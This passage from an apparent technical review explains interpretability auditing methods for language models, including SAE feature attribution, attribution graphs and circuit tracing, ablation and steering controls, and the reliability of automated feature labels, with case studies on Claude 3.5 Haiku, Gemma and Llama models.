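This assumption fails at thresholds. Suppose a later feature's strength is the amount by which an earlier feature's strength exceeds 3. If the earlier strength is 8, the later one is 5. The gradient is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the earlier feature lowers the later one by 8, but it can only fall by 5. The formula can also underestimate an effect. If the earlier feature keeps another feature below its threshold, the gradient is zero, so the formula predicts no change, even though removing the earlier feature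 would switch the other one on.

In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) tested two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, using TopK dictionaries, which keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features on each token. Setting one feature to zero changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. When that happened, the features that switched on or off accounted for about three quarters or more of the squared change in feature strengths. For one pair of dictionaries, the usual linear prediction had a median error of 0.74, where 0 is exact and 1 is no better than predicting no change. Choosing the active features again after the predicted change reduced the error to 0.12.

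However, in a test of subject-verb agreement, the better prediction of feature strengths gave a worse prediction of the model's output. The features that switched on and off implied a larger change in the activation than the model made, so some of the switching seems to come from the dictionary's cut-off rather than from the model. With a plain ReLU dictionary, features that crossed zero accounted for only 5% of the squared change. JumpReLU strengths also jump at a threshold, but the number of active features isn't fixed, so Li's figures may not carry over to Gemma Scope.

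### Building an attribution graph

SAE features describe what an activation contains, but between two layers their effects still have to pass through an MLP with thousands of nonlinear neurons. A transcoder replaces those neurons with features that read the MLP's input and write its output. The direct effect of feature $s$ on the input to a later feature $t$ is then

$$A_{s \to t} = f_s \; (d_s \cdot w_t)$$

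where $d_s$ is the direction that $s$ writes and $w_t$ holds the encoder weights of $t$. Attention adds further routes between features. To keep these linear as well, researchers hold the attention pattern, which is how much each token takes from each earlier token, at its value from the original run.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used such connections in nine blind case studies. The researchers picked features at random from GPT-2 Small and tried to work out what each represented without looking at the texts that activated it. For one feature, the connections pointed to a surname and a year inside brackets, followed by a semicolon, as in an academic citation.

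Anthropic turned the idea into a full method in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model. Both papers use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

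The researchers first replace all the MLPs with the transcoder. The result, called the replacement model, is not very accurate. In an 18-layer research model, it gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident. For the prompt under study, the researchers then add back the reconstruction errors and fix the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their original values. These corrections guarantee that the output matches the original exactly, so the match is not evidence that the corrected version works in the same way as the original model.

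An attribution graph is a diagram of this corrected version. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the reconstruction errors and the likely next tokens. Each edge has the weight given by the formula above, extended to include routes through attention. The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold, apart from any constant offset. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because we can't use the transcoder to trace what produced the error.

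The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node to add up to 1. A node's influence on the answer is the sum over all paths from it to the answer, where each path counts as the product of its edges. In matrix form, if $A$ holds the rescaled edges, the influences are

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

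where $I$ is the identity matrix and each power of $A$ covers paths of one length.

Suppose the logit for "Austin" receives 3 from a "say Austin" feature and 1 from an error node, and the "say Austin" feature receives 3 from a Texas feature and 1 from a "say a capital" feature. Dividing each input by the total for its target gives 0.75 and 0.25 in both cases. The Texas feature's influence on the answer is then $0.75 \times 0.75 \approx 0.56$, and that of "say a capital" is about 0.19. The Texas feature would have the same influence if it suppressed "say Austin" with an edge of $-3$, because the calculation ignores signs. An auditor therefore has to check the original edges to see whether a feature promoted or suppressed the answer.

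By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the total influence, then prune the edges between them. This removes about 90% of the nodes. For one prompt, it left 55 nodes, compared with 236 when keeping 95% of the influence. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) saves memory earlier in the process by tracing back from only the 7,500 most influential features.

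The researchers then group nodes with similar roles by hand, because no automatic method they tried worked well enough. They also calculate a replacement score, which is the share of influence on the answer that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. In the example above, the score would be 0.75 if tokens supplied all the input to the Texas and "say a capital" features. On one real prompt, it was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

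This difference matters for Gemma, since most of its published transcoders cover one layer each. Lieberum and colleagues found that, with the same number of active features, their transcoders for Gemma 2 2B raised the model's loss more than SAEs trained on MLP outputs did. On 30 prompts, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than the model's own neurons when 10 to 100 units were active, while TopK transcoders did not. Auditors can build these graphs themselves with *circuit-tracer*, a free library announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). It computes and displays the graph and lets the user set features to any value.

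### Ablation, steering and their controls

An estimate of a feature's effect needs an experiment to confirm it. The auditor picks a target strength $\tau$ and replaces the activation $x$ with

$$x' = x + (\tau - f_i)\, d_i$$

then lets the rest of the model run. In an ablation, $\tau$ is zero or the feature's average strength. In steering, the auditor adds a chosen multiple of the direction. If a feature has strength 8, an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, zero ablation subtracts $8 d_i$, mean ablation subtracts $5 d_i$, and steering up by two standard deviations adds $3 d_i$. The rest of the activation, including the reconstruction error, stays as it was.

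A change in the answer doesn't show that the edited feature in particular mattered, since edits to many other features might have changed the answer too. Nourbakhsh and colleagues therefore repeated their edits on five randomly chosen features in each run. They chose only among features that were active on the test questions, which makes the comparison much fairer. Most features in a dictionary are inactive on any given prompt, and setting an inactive feature to zero does nothing, so almost any active feature would look important compared with one picked at random from the whole dictionary.

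The edits should also be the same size, because larger edits usually have larger effects. If the directions have length 1, the size of an edit on one token is the difference between $\tau$ and $f_i$. Edits made to two features by the same rule can therefore differ greatly in size if the features' averages or standard deviations differ. The effect also depends on how many tokens are edited. Nourbakhsh and colleagues edit every token in a stretch of text, so setting a feature to its average can activate it on tokens where it was inactive.

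Suppose zeroing the Texas feature lowers the margin by 1.1. If equally large edits to random active features lower it by 0.1 to 0.3, the Texas feature has an unusually large effect. If they lower it by about 1, the auditor has learned only that the answer is sensitive to edits of this size.

An oversized edit can make a minor contributor look like the main cause. If a feature contributes 0.3 logits to a margin of 2, setting it to zero leaves a margin of 1.7, and the answer stays the same. Setting it to minus ten times its original strength removes $11 \times 0.3 = 3.3$ logits, if the effect stays proportional, and the answer flips even though the feature supplied only 15% of the original margin. Feature strengths also never fall below zero in normal use, so the edited activation may be unlike any that occurred in training.

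Researchers trained a model to favour chocolate in recipes. When a user asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". In the graph, the features for this trained bias contributed only weakly to the answer, and several routes that didn't depend on them contributed more. Steering against the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". This showed that the features could change the answer, but not that they were its main cause.

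### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the Dallas prompt to find out whether it works out the state first or has memorised the answer. The graph contained both routes. In the first, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated a group that promotes saying the name of a capital. The Texas and "say a capital" groups then both promoted "Austin", partly through a "say Austin" group. The second route consisted of direct positive edges from the Dallas features to the "Austin" features.

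The researchers tested the graph by setting each group to a negative multiple of its original strength. They fixed the labels and groups before measuring the results. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas and "say Austin" groups but barely changed "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" and left Texas largely unchanged. When they suppressed the "say a capital" group, the model output something other than a capital.

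The researchers then identified a group of California features from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas group and activated the California group on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than the suppression tests, because a large disturbance could easily stop the model from saying "Austin" but is unlikely to produce the capital of the chosen state by accident. Some replacements with places that are not US states also worked, but they needed a stronger intervention.

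The swap shows that the model can use a representation of the state to choose the capital, but not how much of the original answer came from that route rather than the direct one. The group names also simplify what the features do. One of the Texas features responds to law and government in Texas, which has little to do with this question. Another feature, in a late layer, made "Austin" less likely, and the researchers suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence.

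Some of the agreement between graph and experiment was also guaranteed. Ameisen and colleagues explain that, with attention patterns fixed, suppressing a feature almost has to affect the features it connects to directly, because the experiment uses the same weights as the graph. The indirect effects, especially those on the output, are the informative results. They also had some freedom in choosing the edits. They usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect, and they often had to set features to negative strengths because setting them to zero changed the output too little. They suspect this is because their edits capture only part of each mechanism.

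### Where attribution graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are among the successes. An auditor who has to explain one particular answer can't choose an easier prompt.

Attribution graphs often fail to explain answers to multiple-choice questions. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", which doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as correct. The model had used attention to move information from the correct option, and the graph takes attention patterns as given rather than explaining them. The researchers later found three features that fire on correct options, and editing these features affected the answer. *Tracing Attention Computation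 Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns through pairs of interacting features.

Reconstruction errors can also block the trace. When a user asked for password-stealing software in oddly capitalised and misspelled text, the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. The graph also omits inactive features by default, even if their suppression decided the answer.

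Even a complete graph describes the replacement model, which may reach the same output as the original model in a different way. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from single-layer transcoders contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, and showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other. The cross-layer transcoder merged the repeated features into early ones, which made the graph easier to read but hid the reinforcement.

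Ameisen and colleagues measured this gap in two ways on their 18-layer model. Over 20 prompts, they compared how much one feature influenced another in the graph with how much ablating the first changed the second. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 means both give the same order. They also made the same edit in the original model and in the corrected replacement model. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The match got much worse over further layers, especially in the size of the changes. Predictions are therefore more reliable for nearby features than for a long chain of them.

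A graph also covers only one prompt. In a joint review by researchers from five organisations, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen compare it to a record of one run of a program. A graph can show how a model added 57 and 39, but not directly how the model adds in general. Finding nothing suspicious in a graph is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would quite likely miss the computation that matters for safety.

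## Does a feature mean what its label says?

The Dallas graph is easy to follow because its nodes have labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". In a dictionary with tens of thousands of features, a language model usually writes the labels, and nobody checks most of them. If a label is wrong, an auditor can accurately measure the feature's effect on the answer and still give the wrong reason for the answer.

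### How a language model writes and scores labels

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduces an open-source system for labelling features in bulk. The system runs the model on 10 million tokens of text and records where each feature is active. A second language model then reads 40 passages that activate the feature, each 32 tokens long with the active tokens marked, and writes a short description. For example, it labelled a feature that fires in phrases such as "will return to" and "were forced to retreat" as words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. Labelling a million features costs about $200.

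Cunningham and colleagues scored their labels by simulation. A language model is given only the label and predicts the feature's strength on every token of other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Paulo and colleagues added tests that need less compute. In detection, the scoring model predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model predicts whether the label fits those tokens. A label that names the right words but omits the context the feature also requires can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

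A high score is weaker evidence for a label than it seems. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features with their labels. The software that builds these tests marks passages more heavily where the feature is inactive than where it is active (on average, 3.6 marks versus 1.9 for GPT-2 Small). Chen wrote a rule that counts the marks and ignores the label. On 1,001 stored tests, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, where 0.5 is guessing, while the language models that read the labels reached 0.838. The rule must be given the number of marks on inactive passages in advance. A version that doesn't need this number still scored higher than the language models on 500 further GPT-2 features (0.902 versus 0.844), but its lead on 27 tests of Gemma 2 features was too uncertain to show that it was better.

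Chen found no sign that the language models exploited the number of marks, and the result doesn't show that published rankings of features are wrong. The labels do contain real information. When Chen cut new passages at random points to remove clues about where the feature peaks, a scoring model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the true strengths, compared with 0.01 when the labels were shuffled.

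*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in label scores to the settings of the labelling system, so an auditor shouldn't compare scores from two different systems. Labels also don't carry over from one dictionary to another. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that only 30% of the features in one Llama 3 8B dictionary reappeared when training started from different random weights.

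### What the strongest passages leave out

Many labels describe only the passages where a feature is most active. For example, the Arabic-script feature described earlier reliably indicates Arabic script only when it is strongly active. When it is very weakly active, an auditor who trusts the label would be wrong three times out of four.

Choosing the passages differently doesn't fully solve this. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the passages that activate a feature most strongly tend to be short and accurate about those passages but miss weaker activations. Labels written from passages sampled across the whole range of activation strengths cover more cases, but some are too vague to be useful.

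An auditor can test a label by writing new sentences that fit it and checking whether the feature fires. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of labels that fail this test. One feature was labelled "third-person singular verbs" on Neuronpedia, but text written to match the label didn't activate it. The feature responds instead to the word "Hates" in film titles. Another had a label about web development instructions, and matching text produced no activity at all. The paper uses these cases to show the advantage of its own labelling method, so we can't infer from them how common such errors are.

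### Why a silent feature does not show an absent concept

The opposite error is to assume that a feature fires whenever its label applies. This assumption is unsafe because of feature absorption, which the Matryoshka training in Gemma Scope 2 is meant to reduce. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied absorption using the task of naming a word's first letter, where the right answer is always known. For each letter, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that learns from activations with known answers.

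In layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 of one Gemma Scope dictionary looked like a detector for words beginning with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are correct and the share of S words it detects, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not fire on "short", although a probe on the model's activations detected the S and the model could spell the word. A narrower feature, 1085, fired instead. It responds to variants of "short" such as "SHORT".

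Chanin and colleagues then checked whether the narrower feature carried the information about the letter. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of feature 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much along the probe's direction. Ablating it reduced the lead of "S" over the other letters far more than ablating any other feature did. After the researchers removed the part of its direction that points along the probe's, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect. So the model was getting the letter from a feature that any labelling system would call "short".

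Absorption can lower the sparsity penalty without making the reconstruction worse. Suppose "begins with S" and "is the word short" are two directions of length 1 at right angles. With a separate feature for each, the word "short" activates both at strength 1, and the penalty is $2\lambda$. If the second feature's direction is instead the sum of the two, that feature alone reconstructs the activation just as perfectly. The sum has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty falls to $1.41\lambda$. A penalty that counts active features, as in JumpReLU, falls from $2\lambda$ to $\lambda$. In an experiment with four made-up properties, an SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one property occurred only together with another.

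Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser ones. They think their measure underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only if the letter's own features don't activate at all and one other feature has by far the largest effect. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where attention has already moved the letter to later tokens. *SAEBench* includes a later version that compares contributions along the probe's direction without any ablation, so it works at every layer. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from letters to families of concepts.

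Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for features that often fail to activate on text similar to the text that activates them, without choosing a concept first. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of these also activated the feature. They used a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million features, for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with very good label scores, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human raters who didn't know which passages were which judged 79% of the new passages that didn't activate the feature indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that did.

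That is a failure rate of about 6%, but only among the features left after Tian and colleagues excluded nearly 80% of those they sampled. They excluded features that were rare or didn't reliably fire on shortened versions of their own examples, so the remaining features were probably the simpler ones. Sensitivity was also lower on average in larger dictionaries.

A model may still represent a request as harmful when the feature labelled "harmful request" is inactive. That information may be in a narrower feature, perhaps one for a particular poison, or in the reconstruction error. An auditor who has labelled examples of harmful requests can train a probe and run it on the same activation. Without examples, the auditor can still check whether the directions of the active features overlap with that of the inactive one.

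### Good labels from models that have learned nothing

A label can score well even when its feature reflects nothing the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of them with random weights. They labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores dropped to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

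A random network still gives similar activations to repeated occurrences of a word, which is enough for an SAE to build a feature for "file" or "span". Such features are easy to label. Heap and colleagues found that features from the random networks mostly fired on one or a few distinct tokens, at every depth. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. Average label scores didn't reflect this difference.

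The result shows that a high average label score isn't enough to show that an SAE has found something the model learned. SAEs may still find such things, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. They cite earlier work on chess, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones.

Commenters in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, mostly blamed the scoring. One noted that all three random-model features they checked in the paper's appendix were single-token features. The discussion also quotes Anthropic's 2023 control experiment on a one-layer model with random weights, where the SAE produced many single-token features and the researchers could make little sense of the others. This fits Heap and colleagues' finding that small random models scored noticeably worse than small trained ones.

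The objection about scoring is fair, but tests that look better have the same weakness. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with some parts frozen at random values came close to fully trained ones at picking out a concept with a single feature, and did about as well at changing one property of the model's output while leaving others alone. An auditor therefore needs evidence about the particular feature, because a good average score for the dictionary is a poor guide to any one feature.

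### The search for a reasoning feature

Labels are hardest to trust when they describe something the model does rather than something in the text. Several groups have reported features for reasoning. Such a feature would be useful to an auditor because it might show whether the model had worked out its answer. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested these features in 22 configurations covering several models, layers and datasets.

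They chose candidates in the same way as earlier studies. They took 1,000 passages of written reasoning, from either hard mathematics problems or general questions, and 1,000 passages of ordinary text. Each was at most 64 tokens long. For every passage they recorded a feature's highest strength, and they ranked the features by Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_R - \bar{a}_N}{s}$$

Here $\bar{a}_R$ and $\bar{a}_N$ are the average highest strengths on reasoning and ordinary text, and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation of the two groups. The top 100 features became candidates. In the main experiments, on Gemma 3 and a Llama model trained to reason, their average $d$ was between 0.68 and 1.04, so they separated the two kinds of text.

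Next, the researchers found the words on which each candidate was most active and inserted a few of them, usually three, into ordinary text. They tried eight ways of inserting them and kept the one with the largest effect, again measured by $d$. In the main experiments, this made 45% to 90% of the candidates more active by at least $d = 0.2$. The results for Gemma 2 and the standard Llama 3.1 8B were as follows.

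| Model and layer | Source of reasoning text | Large effect ($d \ge 0.8$) | Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | Small (0.2 to 0.5) | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | mathematics | 2% | 18% | 36% | 44% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | general questions | 1% | 7% | 35% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 21 | mathematics | 8% | 9% | 29% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 21 | general questions | 6% | 4% | 33% | 57% |
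| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | mathematics | 37% | 18% | 28% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | general questions | 26% | 17% | 24% | 33% |

Counting small effects is a lenient standard when only the best of eight attempts matters. In Gemma 2, about half the candidates barely reacted to the inserted words, and most of the others reacted weakly. The evidence that these features detect single words is much stronger for Llama and Gemma 3 4B, where up to 66% of the candidates showed a large effect.

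Candidate features that didn't react might still respond to a style of writing. For up to 20 of them per configuration, Gemini 3 Pro generated a hypothesis about what the feature responded to, using the passages that activated it, and then tried to generate two kinds of counterexample. The first was text that fit the hypothesis but contained no reasoning. It counted if the feature's activation exceeded half of the maximum it had reached on reasoning text. The second was a paraphrase of a reasoning passage, which counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search ended after three successful counterexamples of each kind or ten rounds.

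Gemini classified none of the 248 features in the main experiments as a genuine reasoning feature, and none of the 80 from Gemma 2 or the 37 from Llama 3.1 8B. Feature 1123 in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B is typical. It fires on a worked solution to a problem in which Jane has seven stickers and gives away four. It also fires on an account of stocking a break room with coffee, as long as the account is in the first person and full of words like "first", "next" and "thoroughly". It does not fire on a plainer version of the sticker problem.

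This is good evidence that these features respond to a way of writing, but "none out of 248" partly reflects a strict test. Three counterexamples of each kind were enough to stop the search, and Gemini both wrote the counterexamples and gave the verdict. Ma and colleagues didn't run the same search on features with well-established labels, so it's unclear how many of those would have passed. Some paraphrases also seem to contain less reasoning than the originals. For example, the plainer version of the sticker problem mostly names the operation.

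A small steering experiment adds little evidence. The researchers steered Gemma 3 12B with three of the top candidates, each at twice its maximum strength, and none improved accuracy on two hard benchmarks. They describe the changes as minimal or negative, but one feature reduced accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%. Steering this strong may have damaged the model. They also note that information about reasoning could be spread over many features, which their tests of single features would miss.

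### Why sparsity may favour surface cues

Ma and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect these results. Suppose the activation on reasoning text is

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a cue that most written reasoning shares, such as the word "wait". The vector $g$ is random, has a typical length of about 1, and is spread evenly over $n$ other directions. It stands for all the ways in which one piece of reasoning can differ from another. All the directions are at right angles, and the dictionary contains every one of them.

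Under the older penalty on the size of strengths, each strength shrinks by $\lambda/2$, and anything smaller than that becomes zero. The cue keeps a strength of $a - \lambda/2$. The varied part has a total length of about $b$, but each of its directions holds only about $b/\sqrt{n}$, which falls below the threshold as $n$ grows. On average, the share of its squared length that survives is at most

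$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

With $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.4$ and $n = 100$, the cue keeps a strength of 0.8, or 64% of its squared length. Each of the other directions typically has a strength of 0.1, half the threshold of 0.2. The formula gives an upper limit of 5% for the varied part, and the exact figure is about 1%. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK dictionaries. Their proof doesn't cover JumpReLU, but JumpReLU's flat penalty also removes weak entries, so the bias is probably similar.

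The argument assumes that the cue is the only thing all reasoning passages have in common, which leaves no general direction for reasoning that an SAE could find. If the model did have such a direction, $v_1$ could stand for it, and the same calculation would favour it. The theorem therefore explains how an SAE could learn a feature for "wait" instead of one for reasoning, but we can't use it to determine whether the model has a general representation of reasoning.

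### Describing a feature by its weights

Some features are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, although the passages that activate it have no simple description. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* proposes reading such effects from the weights, without passages or a labelling model. The dot product of a feature's encoder weights with each token's starting vector estimates which tokens activate the feature. Direct logit attribution, applied to every token in the vocabulary, estimates which tokens the feature promotes. For one feature in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, the top tokens include "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen".

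The method counts a feature as having a clear meaning if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling, their vectors are similar, and its effect is concentrated on few tokens. Averaged over layers, 24% of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B pass all three tests. These percentages depend on the thresholds, which the researchers set at the median of a layer two thirds of the way through the model. Llama 3 70B's judgments of features, made without access to the method's classifications, mostly matched them.

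The researchers also ablated 100 of these features per layer in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and measured the logit of each feature's top token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 logits, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for features with no clear token meaning. We would expect a difference, because the researchers chose each token by how strongly the feature's direction points towards it. But the experiment also confirms that the effect persists through the later layers, which direct logit attribution can't show.

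This is only a partial remedy, because about three quarters of Gemma 2's features get no clear description. Some of them probably direct attention, a role that a list of words can't describe. When features were selected because the weights suggested they would change what a token attends to in the next layer, ablating them changed the attention pattern at least 43 times as much, in the median case, as ablating comparison features. Gemma 2 also uses the same vectors for reading tokens and for predicting them, so the two lists for a feature tend to be similar. An auditor often can't tell from them whether the feature recognises a word or promotes it. Even when the list is clear, as it might be for a feature that promotes "wait", the auditor still has to find out whether the model is reconsidering its answer or only writing the word.

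## Does a feature that predicts a wrong answer cause it?

Features that are more active when a model answers wrongly don't necessarily cause its mistakes. As noted earlier, they may only track uncertainty or format. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes a probe for errors that fired in 96% to 100% of cases where the text contained a corrupted value. Removing the value reduced this rate to between 32% and 39%, but accuracy didn't rise in proportion. So what the probe detected was not necessarily the immediate cause of the wrong answers.

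In an October 2026 audit of Gemma 3 1B and 4B, Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested whether SAE features that predict wrong answers also cause them. They looked for features that predict errors, discarded those that seemed to follow the format of the question, and edited some of the rest one at a time to see whether the answers changed.

### Twelve versions of every question

The researchers took up to 4,000 questions from each of eight datasets on subjects such as common sense, popular misconceptions, science and medicine. They used about 60% of the questions to find features, 20% to check them and 20% for the final tests. They made 12 versions of each question by combining three prompt templates with four orders of the answer options. The models answered with a letter only, with reasoning followed by a letter, or with a letter followed by an explanation.

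Several tokens can stand for the same letter, for example "B" with and without a space in front. The researchers therefore combined the logits of these tokens into one score per letter:

$$z_\ell = \log \sum_{v \in T(\ell)} e^{\text{logit}_v}$$

where $T(\ell)$ is the set of tokens for the letter $\ell$. If two tokens for "B" have logits of 3 and 2, the letter scores 3.31. They calculated the margin from these scores.

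They recorded feature strengths in two layers of each model, using Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 features. They covered the final token of the prompt, the question, the options and any reasoning the model had written. They also recorded strengths separately for the text of the correct option and of the strongest wrong one, which requires an answer key. For each stretch of text, they kept each feature's highest strength.

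When limited to answering with a letter, the 1B model was right 43.8% of the time and the 4B model 58.6%. In nearly all their errors, the models gave a wrong letter a probability of at least 70%. These confident errors occurred on 52.0% of all test prompts for the 1B model and 39.3% for the 4B model.

### How well do features predict errors?

Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on up to 1,000 features at a time. At the final token, the mean AUROC was 0.715 for distinguishing wrong answers from correct ones and 0.739 for distinguishing confident errors from confident correct answers. Results varied a lot between datasets. The mean for distinguishing wrong from correct answers was 0.865 on HaluEval, where the model chooses between a supported answer and a made-up one, but only 0.630 on FEVER, where it judges claims without seeing the evidence.

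Features in the question text reached 0.569, barely better than guessing. This is unsurprising because the model hasn't read the options at that point. Features in the options reached 0.662, and features in the model's written reasoning reached 0.740.

### Is the feature following the format?

A feature can predict errors for trivial reasons. If a model does badly whenever the correct answer is option D, a feature that tracks the letter D will predict its errors on every subject. The researchers gave each feature four scores to catch such cases:

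- The letter score is the share of the variation in a feature's strength that depends on which letter is correct, with the question and template held fixed.
- The template score does the same for the three templates, with the question and the order of the options held fixed.
- The order score measures how much the strength varies when only the order of the options changes.
- The text score is the feature's strongest association with properties such as the length, subject or wording of the text.

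Suppose a feature has strength 6 whenever the correct answer is option A and 0 otherwise. The letter explains all the variation within each question, so the feature's letter score is as high as possible. A feature that has strength 6 on every chemistry question, whatever the order of the options, gets a letter score of zero but probably a high text score.

The researchers converted each score to a percentile among the features tested in the same setting and took the highest of the four percentiles as the feature's artifact risk. They rejected any feature whose risk exceeded 0.80 in any setting that contributed to its ranking.

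This cut-off is stricter than it sounds. By definition, a fifth of the features are above the 80th percentile on each score, even if no feature depends much on format. If the four scores were unrelated, $0.8^4 = 41\%$ of features would pass in a single setting, and $0.41^3 \approx 7\%$ would pass in three unrelated settings. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also warn that the risk is not a probability. A feature that fails is more strongly linked to the format or the text than most others, but the link may still be weak.

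The initial ranking covered 81,304 units, each a single feature in one dictionary. Only 2,205 passed the artifact test and met the other requirements, which included evidence from at least two datasets. The researchers kept the 300 with the strongest evidence, then used direct logit attribution to choose 55 whose directions favoured the correct or the wrong answer strongly enough. Of these, 26 still had a tag for a possible artifact or a particular subject.

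### Editing 55 features

For each feature, the researchers chose the test prompts on which it was most active, up to ten per dataset and edit location. On each prompt, they edited the feature in five ways: setting it to zero, setting it to its average, and raising it by one, two or four standard deviations. For comparison, they applied the same edits to random active features. A repair turns a wrong answer into the correct one, and a breakage does the reverse.

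| Features | Place of the edit | Edits | Repairs | Breakages | Average size of the margin change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | question | 21,110 | 16 | 17 | 0.158 |
| Random | question | 15,150 | 1 | 9 | 0.135 |
| Selected | options | 20,170 | 19 | 19 | 0.216 |
| Random | options | 13,395 | 7 | 4 | 0.159 |
| Selected | final token | 2,500 | 2 | 9 | 0.154 |
| Random | final token | 9,950 | 18 | 22 | 0.237 |

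Edits to selected features in the question and options together corrected 0.189% of initially wrong cases, compared with 0.058% for random features. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.024 to 0.257 percentage points, so the selected features seem to have some extra influence. But these edits corrected 35 wrong answers and made 36 correct answers wrong, so using them to fix the model would not have improved its overall accuracy.

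The difference in repairs also looks larger than it is, because one answer can count up to five times. The 35 repairs by selected features come from only 14 combinations of a feature and a prompt, while the eight repairs by random features come from eight. At least one edit repaired the answer in about 0.38% of the initially wrong combinations for selected features and 0.29% for random ones. Most of the threefold gap comes from answers that flipped under several edits. This suggests that the selected features have a more consistent effect, but not that they could repair many more answers.

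At the final token, random features moved the margin more than selected ones did. Selected features moved it more in the question and options, but their advantage shrank when Nourbakhsh and colleagues adjusted for the size of the edits and other differences. After that adjustment, the advantage was still clear in the options, but not in the question or in the two combined.

The rarity of flips is weaker evidence against the features than it seems. Editing the selected features in the question and options changed the margin by 0.187 on average, but changed the probability of the correct answer by only 0.15 percentage points. If that probability had started at 50%, the same margin change would have moved it by nearly five points. The model must therefore have been almost certain on most of the edited prompts, so a small change was unlikely to flip its answer.

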